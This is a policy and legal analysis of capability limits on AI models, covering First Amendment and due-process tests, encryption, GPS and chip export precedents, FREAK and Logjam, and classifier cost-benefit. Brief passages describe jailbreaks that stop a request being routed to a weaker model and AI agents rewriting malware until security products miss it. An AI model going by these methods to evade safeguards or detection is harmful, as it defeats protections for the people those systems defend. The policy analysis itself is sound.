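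Model weights are harder to treat as speech than source code is, because nobody can read them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mostly serve as instructions for a machine. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also concludes that weights should not get First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher would protect a model's algorithms but not its weights.

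The opposing view is that language models are themselves "pure speech", because developers build them from human expression and they model expressive activity. One contributor to Lawfare argues on this basis that limits on them should face the strictest test. That argument seems too broad, since something built from expression is not necessarily expression itself. But the sceptics also dismiss the speech claim a little too quickly. Researchers publish weights so that other researchers can study them, which is the kind of exchange that persuaded the judges in *Junger*, and a government that restricts a model file because of the answers the model will produce is concerned with more than how the file works.

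In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech and proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. These protections would slow the government somewhat, but they are prudent because a system without them could be struck down the first time a judge decides that weights are speech.

A model's answers look much more like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. The law professor Peter Salib argues that they are nobody's, because ChatGPT can produce endless opinions that neither its developer nor its user ever held. In his view, an answer doesn't express the developer's thoughts, just as a child's remark doesn't express its parents' thoughts. He would still give answers some weaker protection, because the government burdens human speech when it restricts what people can listen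 to or the tools they use to speak, such as loudspeakers.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, gives two reasons for full protection. The first is editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as expression, and Barthold thinks a developer makes similar choices when it selects training data and shapes a model's guardrails. This argument is strong against a law that dictates a model's political tone, but weak for a developer that trained its model to refuse to write exploits, because it can hardly claim that an exploit is its message. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also warned in *Moody* that a company's link to protected expression may weaken when it hands the decisions to an AI system.

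Barthold's second reason is that users have a right to receive information, whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. A nurse who asks a model about drug interactions has a similar interest in the answer, even if no human wrote it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output.

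The right to receive information is the strongest of these arguments, but it applies only when a model gives someone information, such as an explanation of a security flaw. It doesn't extend to a model breaking into a hospital's server on a user's instructions, where the only information anyone might receive is the patients' files.

### Testing one rule

If Congress capped the cyber ability of public AI models, whether the law survived a constitutional challenge would depend on which of several tests the court applied. In this example, a model is public if anyone can buy access to it or download its weights, and the law measures cyber ability by how often the model turns known security flaws into working exploits.

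| Test | When it applies | What the government must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The rule does not restrict speech | A legitimate aim and a reasonable link to it | Survives easily |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content | An important aim, without burdening much more speech than necessary | Probably survives |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule restricts speech because of its subject or message | A compelling aim and the least restrictive effective means | Uncertain |
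| Prior restraint | Officials stop speech before publication | Grave and immediate harm or, for a licensing system, strict procedural safeguards | Depends on whether developers need approval |

If weights and answers are not speech, only the first test applies and the developer has almost no case. A contributor to Lawfare comes close to this position, arguing that a law may restrict weights because of what they enable and that courts have repeatedly upheld such laws even for source code, which is far more expressive than weights.

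Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that the danger is real and that the rule would directly and materially reduce it. AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by months supports both sides, but a court would probably accept a few months' head start as a real benefit if defenders use it. The rule would be harder to defend if its test counted finding flaws as well as exploiting them, because it would then burden much ordinary security work.

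Whether strict scrutiny applies depends on why the law singles out cyber ability. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a dispute over a church's roadside signs, the Supreme Court held that a rule is based on content if it treats speech differently because of its topic. Hacking is a topic, so a challenger could argue that the law is based on content. The government would answer that its test counts programs that work when run, and that a model could still explain every famous cyberattack. That is a good answer for this rule, but it would not save a law that forbade models to discuss hacking.

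If the court applied strict scrutiny anyway, the developer of a hosted model could name several less restrictive measures, including filters, vetted accounts and monitoring, and a flat limit on hosted models might well fail because of them. These measures do not exist for open weights, so the government could more easily show that it had no other choice there. But putting a file online for everyone is closer to publishing a book than running a paid service is, which makes a judge more likely to apply strict scrutiny in the first place. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

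### Asking permission before release

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that stop speech before anyone hears it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher describe the standard for such cases as a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

The government has met something like that standard at least once. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case some months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A judge may be willing to block publication of a dangerous design, but an order against one publisher does little once others have the design.

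The imagined cyber rule is not a prior restraint if a developer can run the published test, release a model that passes, and face a penalty only if it broke the law. It is one if weights are speech and every release has to wait for an official's approval. Courts allow some licensing of speech, with safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove there that the law did not protect it. Licensing rules that don't depend on content need fewer safeguards, but officials must still follow clear standards that a court can enforce.

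Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could be constitutional, because its procedures can include such safeguards. They are less optimistic about laws that classify AI research, which they consider a classic prior restraint. An is-informed letter would be harder to defend than a licensing system, because it has no deadline and ECRA rules out ordinary judicial review. The *Bernstein* panel found both faults, among others, in the encryption rules.

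### How national security reasons fare

Judges give the government considerable leeway when it cites national security, and the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the best recent example. A 2024 law barred American companies from providing services to TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its US operation was separated from Chinese control. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it unanimously.

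The Supreme Court relied on the danger that China could use TikTok to collect data about Americans, and accepted Congress's prediction without requiring proof that China had already done so. The government had also worried that China might manipulate what users saw, but the Court did not rest its decision on that reason, which was much closer to regulating content. The lower court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law anyway.

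A government defending the cyber rule could draw on the TikTok ruling. It would not have to wait until someone used a public model to shut down a hospital, and its concern about working exploits is closer to the concern about data in that case than to the one about propaganda. But the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and that a foreign adversary's control of the app justified treating it differently, and Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies. Congress had also debated TikTok and passed a statute, while the June order was a letter from one official. Judges have less reason to defer to a prediction if they haven't been shown who made it or how.

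### When nobody tells the developer the standard

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice of the reasons and a chance to answer them. A developer must first show that it had a liberty or property interest to lose. The government would cite an old Supreme Court decision holding that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic could reply that it had existing contracts with American customers and, in practice, lost those sales too. For future licensing laws, Mark and Scher advise regulators to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

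The government must give some reasons for its actions even when it relies on secret evidence. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit considered a presidential order that made Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The court held that officials should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. A developer could cite this ruling to argue that Lutnick had to give Anthropic at least the unclassified part of the case against Fable 5.

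In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court decided in 1908 that Chicago's health inspectors could seize 47 barrels of poultry they believed had gone bad and leave the owner to sue later. The same reasoning can fairly be applied to a dangerous model for the first few days, but the argument that there was no time to write down a reason is weaker after 18 days of negotiation.

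A law can also violate due process if it is so vague that people cannot know what it forbids or officials can enforce it as they please. The June letter was not vague in that sense because it made clear whom Anthropic had to keep out, but it did not make clear how to get the restriction lifted. Just Security suggested at the time that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would end it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. This guidance would also have helped Anthropic's rivals, who could not tell whether they would be restricted next.

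Vagueness would be a bigger problem if Congress made the government's classified test of cyber abilities compulsory. A developer could then break the law by exceeding a limit it had never seen. Officials could reduce the problem by telling each developer its result before release, since courts are more forgiving of unclear business regulation when a company can ask for clarification in advance. Officials would still have to explain why one company's model failed and another's passed.

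### Limits as the price of a contract

The government does not have to buy from anyone, but under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine it may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right. Congress had offered money to groups fighting AIDS abroad only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down that condition because it controlled what the groups professed outside the programme the government was funding.

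By the same reasoning, a city may specify the model it buys, but it goes beyond its contract if it also requires the supplier to weaken every other model. But the unconstitutional conditions doctrine protects the company only if the requirement burdens a constitutional right, so the outcome still depends on whether a model or its answers are speech. Courts might uphold a condition about exploits even if they would strike down one about political opinions.

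Nicolas McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that the First Amendment problem is clearest in rules about the documents that set out developers' values for their models. Those documents are written by people and express the company's views about how a model should behave. A federal agency may choose a model whose values it likes, but it would have a much weaker legal case for requiring the supplier to rewrite the document for the model it offers everyone else.

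Informal pressure can raise the same problem. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a state regulator may not threaten insurers to punish a gun-rights group for its advocacy. A developer that delayed a model at the government's request could rely on the case if it showed that the government had made a real threat and aimed to suppress speech. OpenAI's 12-day delay of GPT-5.6 would be a poor test case because the company agreed to it and officials seem to have worried about hacking, not about ideas in the model's output.

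### Designs likeliest to survive

A limit on public models should start with a statute that names what it covers, including hosted access and sales inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would do only part of this because it would not cover domestic sales. It would also amend ECRA, so it would probably leave in place that law's exemption from ordinary court review. Congress could restore review for AI models by adding a sentence or two.

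The statute also needs a threshold that developers can measure. Publishing every test question would let a company train its model to fail them, but the government can publish the method and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress could address this by specifying the kind of ability that counts and letting an agency adjust the score, as long as the agency publishes an explanation each time.

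When officials block a particular model, they should give the developer written reasons and publish as much of them as they safely can. A judge can read the classified parts in private. The law could let officials delay a release for a short fixed period, perhaps two weeks. After that, they would have to persuade a court to keep blocking the model or allow its release. Two weeks is enough time to test a suspected jailbreak, and a company might rather wait that long than sue.

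An exception that legitimate users can readily use would make the rule easier to defend, because the limit would obstruct less lawful work. *Lamont* suggests that judges will be suspicious if people must identify themselves to an official before they can read ordinary information, so the vetting should cover only the dangerous abilities. A city health department's security staff could then apply for the stronger model to test their own network, while a clerk in the same department could go on summarising records without applying.

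## Earlier capability limits on encryption, satellite navigation and chips

The US government has limited the performance of civilian products before. It capped the strength of exported encryption software in the 1990s, added an error to the public GPS signal until 2000, and since 2022 has restricted the chips that American companies may sell to China. In each case officials worried about a small number of users, but many others also got a worse product. Fifteen years after the encryption limit ended, researchers were still finding security holes it had left behind.

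### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An eavesdropper with no better method can try every key, which cryptographers call a brute-force attack, and each extra bit doubles the work this takes.

American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but the State Department treated most of it as a munition when it was exported. From 1992, mass-market software could be exempted from those rules if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the controls were meant to delay the spread of encryption that US intelligence agencies could not read, and to let officials monitor and influence what companies were building.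 The council could find no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

The table shows how much depended on that figure.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 75 bits | 3.8 × 10²² | 1.2 million years |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 39 billion years |

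On average, an attacker finds the key after trying about half of the possible keys. The 56-bit row is the strength of the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government helped develop in 1977. The last two rows come from *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), written by seven cryptographers whom a software industry group hired to work out what businesses needed. The paper recommended at least 75 bits at the time and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for another 20 years, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996).

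People outside government could break 40-bit keys in the mid-1990s, even though few of them could test a billion keys a second. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, recovered the name and address from a test order sent through Netscape's web browser. He found the key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found a 40-bit key in eight days, using a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. At its rate of about 830,000 keys a second, the computer would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and roughly 2,750 years to try every 56-bit one.

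A year later, someone broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later spent less than $250,000 to show that 56-bit keys were also vulnerable. An effort using nearly 100,000 PCs broke one in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

### How an export limit reached American users

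A software company could make a version with strong encryption for Americans and a weak one for everybody else, or sell the weak one everywhere. Writing a second version was fairly cheap, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting it cost much more. For that reason, and because about half of the industry's sales were abroad, many companies made only the weak one.

Netscape made two versions of its browser. The boxed version sold in the United States and Canada could use 128-bit keys, while the version on its website was limited to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft was similarly shipping Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace the module, but the National Research Council expected that many would not. In 1996, a city health department was free to buy the strongest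 encryption on the market, but a clerk who downloaded the free browser would send patients' details under a key that a student could break in about a week.

Some companies removed more cryptography than the law required. One told the council that it had removed all cryptography from a product, including the part that verified users at login, which it could have exported without much trouble. The council concluded that export controls had weakened the encryption in many products sold inside the United States. The FBI, which wanted the controls, told the council much the same thing.

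The rules allowed exceptions based on need. Banks could use encryption of any strength for money transactions, because national security officials accepted the need to protect the world's financial system. Foreign branches of American companies could usually get licences for stronger products too. The exemptions worked less smoothly in borderline cases. One company waited more than a year for permission to communicate securely with its own foreign offices, after its government contacts had told it to expect routine approval. A multinational's support office in China fell outside the usual exemption because a Chinese company owned the site, and intruders copied files there that encryption might have protected.

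### What the encryption limit gained, and why it ended

The council thought the controls had helped US intelligence somewhat. Few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with built-in encryption, and American suppliers made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so weak encryption in American products kept much foreign traffic readable. Major powers, however, used their own systems. Indifference also seems to explain part of the low use of encryption abroad, since most Americans were not encrypting anything either.

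Critics pointed to the growing number of foreign encryption products. A 1999 study by George Washington University found more than 800 in 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. Such counts overstated how many products a customer could safely buy. A few years earlier, the council had examined brochures for foreign products and found one that accepted a single-character key. But governments with skilled programmers, which were among the most important targets, did not need to buy these products.

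The limit therefore delayed the decline in intelligence agencies' ability to read traffic, mostly traffic from less capable users. Senior intelligence officials had told the council they expected that decline eventually, whatever the government did. How much intelligence the delay produced is secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

In 1996 the council recommended letting companies export 56-bit encryption products easily and raising the threshold periodically as technology improved, Tech Monitor reported. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 56 bits that December. It removed the limit for products with "key recovery", in which a third party kept a spare key that the authorities could obtain. Companies worried that nobody would buy a product whose key the US government could get.

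The administration gave way in September 1999, and in January 2000 it issued rules that allowed exports with keys of almost any length and no spare key. Foreign competition, the broken keys, bills in Congress and the lawsuits by Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger had all added to the pressure for change. Industry could also cite the Economic Strategy Institute, which had estimated that the old policy would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The estimate includes slower growth in businesses that merely depended on encryption, so it is more a sign of companies' concern than a measurement of the loss.

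### The weak modes that stayed behind

When a browser connects securely to a website, they first agree on an encryption method both support. Designers in the 1990s included weak "export-grade" methods, which used 512-bit public keys, so that exported software could connect to American servers. That is short for a public key. Attackers break public keys with mathematics instead of trying every value, so these keys must be much longer than ordinary keys to be equally safe.

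Nobody needed the export methods after 2000, but many server operators left them switched on. In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan of INRIA and his collaborators announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker on the network between a user and a website could alter the browser's opening request to ask for export-grade encryption, and the server would reply with a weak key. The browser should have rejected a key it hadn't requested, but several widely used programs accepted it because of bugs, as the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains. By then anyone could break such a key within hours for as little as $100, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher of security guides, and some servers kept using the same key for a long time.

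Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced a related attack, Logjam. It exploited the design of the security protocol itself, so it affected every modern browser. Logjam targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line using a large public prime number. The server signed the numbers it sent but not the name of the method it had chosen, so an attacker could pass off a 512-bit exchange as a normal one.

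Most of the work in breaking such an exchange depends only on the prime, and 92% of the exposed popular websites used one of two primes. After a week of computing on each prime, the team could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

The table shows the share of servers that still accepted export-grade encryption, which put users at risk. The FREAK figures come from daily scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015).

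| Servers | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, about a week later | Logjam, when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure sites among the top million web domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Secure web servers whose certificates browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | not given |
| Mail servers offering encryption | not given | not given | 14.8% |

These figures are shares of servers that an attacker could have used, and nobody knows how many connections, if any, attackers broke. An attacker also had to control part of the network and, for FREAK, find a user with a faulty browser. But the list of exposed sites still included prominent ones on 10 March 2015, such as those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the federal government's jobs service.

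*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the Logjam paper, draws a general lesson about the "long-term debilitating effects of deliberately weakening cryptography". The government had chosen key sizes that it expected only the National Security Agency could break. Two decades later, faster computers and better algorithms meant that a university team could break them too. The weak methods were still running on servers whose owners may never have heard of the export rules.

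Software makers share the blame, since they had fifteen years to remove the old methods. But they would never have built them without the limit, and the government lifted the limit without a plan to retire the products made to comply with it.

### The civilian GPS signal

The satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcast one signal for the US military and another that anyone can use. Officials feared that an enemy would guide missiles with the public signal, so the Defense Department made it less accurate from 25 March 1990. This feature, called Selective Availability, made a receiver's calculated position drift randomly by up to 100 metres and occasionally more, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000). Military receivers held a code that removed the error.

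The US government added the same error to GPS for all civilian users, from yacht sailors to ambulance drivers. An error of 100 metres is enough to put a vehicle on the wrong street. Engineers got around this with differential GPS, in which a fixed receiver compares its known location with the one GPS gives, then broadcasts the difference so that nearby users can correct their own positions. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, correcting an error that another part of the government was adding, and a capable enemy could have done the same.

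The Gulf War gives another reason to doubt the military gain. In September 1990, as US forces prepared for the war, the Defense Department removed the error from the public signal and did not restore it until July 1991, according to the government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points*. The forces were short of military receivers, and many soldiers were using civilian ones. The United States evidently thought that, in the kind of war for which the limit existed, an accurate public signal would help its own forces more than it would help Iraq.

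Under a 1996 presidential directive, the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals was to end by 2006, but President Bill Clinton ended it at midnight on 1 May 2000. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) predicted that civilian accuracy would improve from 100 metres to 12 metres 95% of the time, and to 6 metres half the time. The military had learned to deny the signal within one region, so it no longer had to degrade it for the whole world. This explains the timing better than the reasons observers offered, such as a wish to help Vice President Al Gore's election campaign.

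Civilian users did not have to buy anything new, because their existing receivers became more accurate. They worried that the error might return until 2007, when the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to the official GPS website's page on *Selective Availability*. Some of the losses could not have been identified in 1990, because they became visible only after new pastimes and services such as geocaching and geotagging appeared, as heise online's *25 years ago* recalls.

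A separate limit on GPS receivers has lasted. Export rules classify receivers that work at missile speeds as missile technology, so makers have traditionally programmed ordinary ones to stop reporting a position above about 1,000 knots (515 metres a second) or 60,000 feet (18 kilometres). US controls on airborne receivers now use a threshold of 600 metres a second. Drivers, hikers and airline passengers stay below these limits. The main complaints come from people who fly high-altitude balloons, because some receivers shut down above the height limit even when the balloon is moving slowly. The cap has survived because it almost never affects ordinary use, whereas the 100-metre error affected every civilian receiver.

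### Weaker chips for China

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export the most powerful of these chips to China. The rule applied to a chip like Nvidia's A100 only if it met both a threshold for processing power and a threshold for the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips, which was set at 600 gigabytes a second.

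Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second and its processing speed unchanged. It later modified its next chip, the H100, in the same way to make the H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of DeepSeek-R1, on about 2,000 H800s.

BIS closed this route a year later with a revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It stopped relying on connection speed and used a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

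TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

The main threshold became a score of 4,800, which a chip reaches if it performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second (300 × 16). A second test covered smaller chips with high performance for their area. The main threshold also covered Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, so Nvidia sold a slightly slower version in China.

For data centres, Nvidia designed the H20, which scored only about 2,400 but had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters a lot when a developer runs a finished model, and the new measure did not include it. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, although it was below the published threshold. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, and officials relented that summer.

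The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed it would refuse licences to export stronger chips to China. In January 2026 it began considering each application for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 as an example. Eligible chips must already be on sale in the United States, so a Chinese buyer with a licence gets the ordinary American product. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has sold to American users.

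The controls have since shifted further towards who uses the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, reminded exporters that they also need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies applies above a total of 12 million TPP. That is about 570 chips at January's performance limit. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

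The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that there was a "higher-than-normal risk" of these countries' chips being passed on, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

American customers have lost little, because a chip is a physical object and Nvidia could sell different versions in different countries. The limits mainly affected buyers in China, including those with harmless uses. A hospital in Shanghai, for example, would have needed more of the weaker chips and more electricity to analyse the same number of X-rays.

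The security gain from the chip limits is hard to measure. DeepSeek's success with H800s shows that a modest cut in chip performance does not stop a skilled developer, but the limits may still have had an effect, since the company might have done more with better chips. Britain's AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models a few months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. That gap is consistent with the limits having slowed Chinese developers, but it could have other causes. The controls have stayed in place partly because American lawmakers regard the country's lead in chips as a key advantage over China.

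### Measuring what a model can do

A regulator can measure the length of an encryption key, the size of a positioning error and the number of operations a chip performs per second. In the 1990s the State Department checked an encryption product by sending the company test data and a key, then comparing the encrypted result with the correct one. Tests of AI models are much less certain. The amount of computing used in training is too weak a guide to which abilities a model has. The obvious alternative is to measure the share of known security flaws that a model turns into working exploits, but that measures performance only on a particular set of tasks.

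BIS used an exact measure to limit chips, but Nvidia cut whatever BIS measured and kept as much as it could of the chips' other capabilities. This was a reasonable way to follow the rule and serve its customers. An AI developer facing one published exploit test would have the same incentive, so a regulator should use several tests and expect to revise them every year or so, as BIS has with chips.

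Limits also go out of date. When the government settled on 40-bit keys, few people had the resources to break one, but by 1997 it took an afternoon. Similarly, a limit on hosted AI models does little to keep a dangerous ability from people once an open-weight model with the same ability is released. The abandoned control on model weights allowed for this by exempting closed models weaker than the best open ones. A capability limit on hosted models could include a similar clause, so that officials would have to justify keeping the limit.

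The speed cap on GPS receivers has worked well because missiles travel so much faster than cars. Designing a dangerous virus may be different enough from a health department's work that a similar limit would barely affect that work. Finding flaws in software is central to programmers' daily work, so a limit on it would be more like the 100-metre error once added to civilian GPS signals, which affected ordinary users.

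In 2021 Nvidia tried to limit one use of a general-purpose product. It programmed a gaming card, the RTX 3060, to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halve the mining speed without slowing games, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. Within about a month the company accidentally published software that removed the limit, and owners who had downloaded it could keep it. A safety classifier similarly detects particular uses of an AI model, and it is more secure on the developer's servers, where customers cannot replace it, than on a machine they control.

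### Keeping two versions apart

Offering separate strong and weak versions is easier with hosted AI models than it was with 1990s software. Netscape could not tell who was downloading its browser, while an AI developer can require an account and revoke it. A second version is also easier to maintain when it uses the same weights and differs only in its filters, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Open-weight models have neither advantage, and anyone can pass on a strong version as easily as a weak one.

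People entitled to the stronger version of a technology may still use the weaker one if it is more convenient. Americans were free to use Netscape's browser with 128-bit encryption, but most downloaded the 40-bit version. A hospital's security team may likewise be eligible for trusted access to an AI model but never apply because the form is long or approval takes a month. A government that relies on trusted access to protect legitimate users should therefore check how many of them have it.

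When one product contains both a strong and a weak version, an attacker can target the mechanism that chooses between them. The FREAK and Logjam attacks forced secure connections to use weak encryption. A jailbreak of Fable 5 does the reverse, keeping a request from being passed to the weaker model. Removing an ability from the model's weights avoids this problem because the product then has no stronger version for an attacker to reach.

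### Whether the weaker version endangers its own users

Weak encryption exposed its users because the weakness that let the US government read their messages also let anyone else with enough computers read them. The strongest lesson of the FREAK and Logjam attacks is that encryption cannot be weakened against only one attacker. That lesson does not apply directly to most limits on AI models. For example, a model that cannot write exploits does not expose the medical records it summarises as a result.

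It comes closer to applying when the model writes software. Suppose a hospital uses a limited model to maintain its records system, and the limit makes the model worse at noticing security flaws. The finished program will contain some flaws that a stronger model would have caught. Katie Moussouris pointed to this danger when she objected to the June order that defenders need the same skills as attackers. Nobody has published a measurement of how many extra flaws a limited model leaves in.

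If the number is large, the damage could outlast the limit, as it did with encryption. A developer can lift a restriction on a hosted model for every customer at once, as the Defense Department did when it ended the GPS error on all its satellites in one night. But programs customers wrote with the limited model would stay in use until somebody checked them.

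## Weighing security gains against losses to civilian users

A capability limit is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. In symbols:

M > V + D

M is the harm the limit prevents, V is the value legitimate users lose, and D is the extra harm that results when defenders have weaker tools. Slightly worse summaries for a city health department count toward V. If a hospital's model refuses to look for a flaw that an attacker later uses, the resulting harm counts toward D, and it falls on patients who may never have used an AI model.

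M counts only marginal risk, so it is zero if every attacker can download an equally good model.

### Four steps from European law

European courts use a more demanding test, called proportionality, when a public measure restricts people's rights or freedoms. The measure must have a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, be necessary, and strike a fair balance between the gain and the burden.

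Stopping attacks on hospitals is a legitimate aim. Using export controls to make a developer more cooperative, which Emil Michael endorsed, is harder to defend. The inequality can't distinguish between these aims because it includes only effects, not motives.

A measure is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim, so here M must be greater than zero. The EU's Court of Justice also expects a government to pursue its aim consistently, so a limit on one company's model is suspect if an equally dangerous rival stays on sale. During the June shutdown, for example, customers could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had completed the same 32-step simulated attack as Mythos Preview, though in only one of ten attempts.

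To decide whether a limit is necessary, a court must compare it with other measures. A limit that prevents $10 million of harm and costs legitimate users and defenders $6 million passes the first test, because its benefits exceed its costs. But if vetting customers would prevent $9.5 million of harm at a cost of $1 million, a court could well find the limit unnecessary.

The last step, fair balance, concerns the people a limit burdens. A limit can produce a large net gain for a country and still ruin a small security firm, so a judge may ask whether the government could have exempted that firm.

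### A million requests

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate safeguard can block mostly harmless ones. In a hypothetical case, customers send a hosted model one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A safety classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one in a hundred blocked requests is harmful.

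Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a harmful request would do and how much a false positive costs. If a false positive wastes $5 of somebody's time, the 9,999 false positives cost about $50,000. The table shows how much harm the classifier prevents at different levels of average harm per harmful request.

| Average harm per harmful request | Harm prevented if attackers have no alternative | Harm prevented if 90% get the same help elsewhere |
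|---|---|---|
| $100 | $9,900 | $990 |
| $1,000 | $99,000 | $9,900 |
| $10,000 | $990,000 | $99,000 |
| $100,000 | $9.9 million | $990,000 |

The classifier breaks even at an average harm of about $505, or $5,050 if nine in ten attackers can get the same help elsewhere. False positives cost more when they interrupt skilled work. At $200 each, they total about $2 million and raise the break-even points to $20,200 and $202,000.

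The example leaves out several complications. An attacker can try again after a block, so a classifier that stops 99% of harmful requests may stop fewer than 99% of attackers. A harmless user can also rephrase the request or accept a weaker model's answer, which makes a false positive less harmful. False positives also cluster among certain users. If security staff send 20,000 of the million requests and receive all the false positives, the classifier blocks half of their requests while its overall error rate stays at 1%.

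### Attacks that used AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A suspected Russian state group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer recognised it. In another case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

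These cases involve serious harm but give only modest support for limiting the most capable models. All the cyberattacks used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found none that used Fable or Mythos, and it says safeguards greatly reduce those two models' ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may be the reason, but the attackers may also have managed well enough with weaker models, Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the months covered, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed.

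Anthropic also thinks AI adds more risk across a whole attack than in exploit writing alone. The Russian group used AI to register web domains, send deceptive emails and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A limit on exploit writing would have left much of this campaign unaffected. Sorting stolen mail is much like summarising medical records, so a developer could not remove that ability without ruining the health department's product.

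### Help for novices in biology

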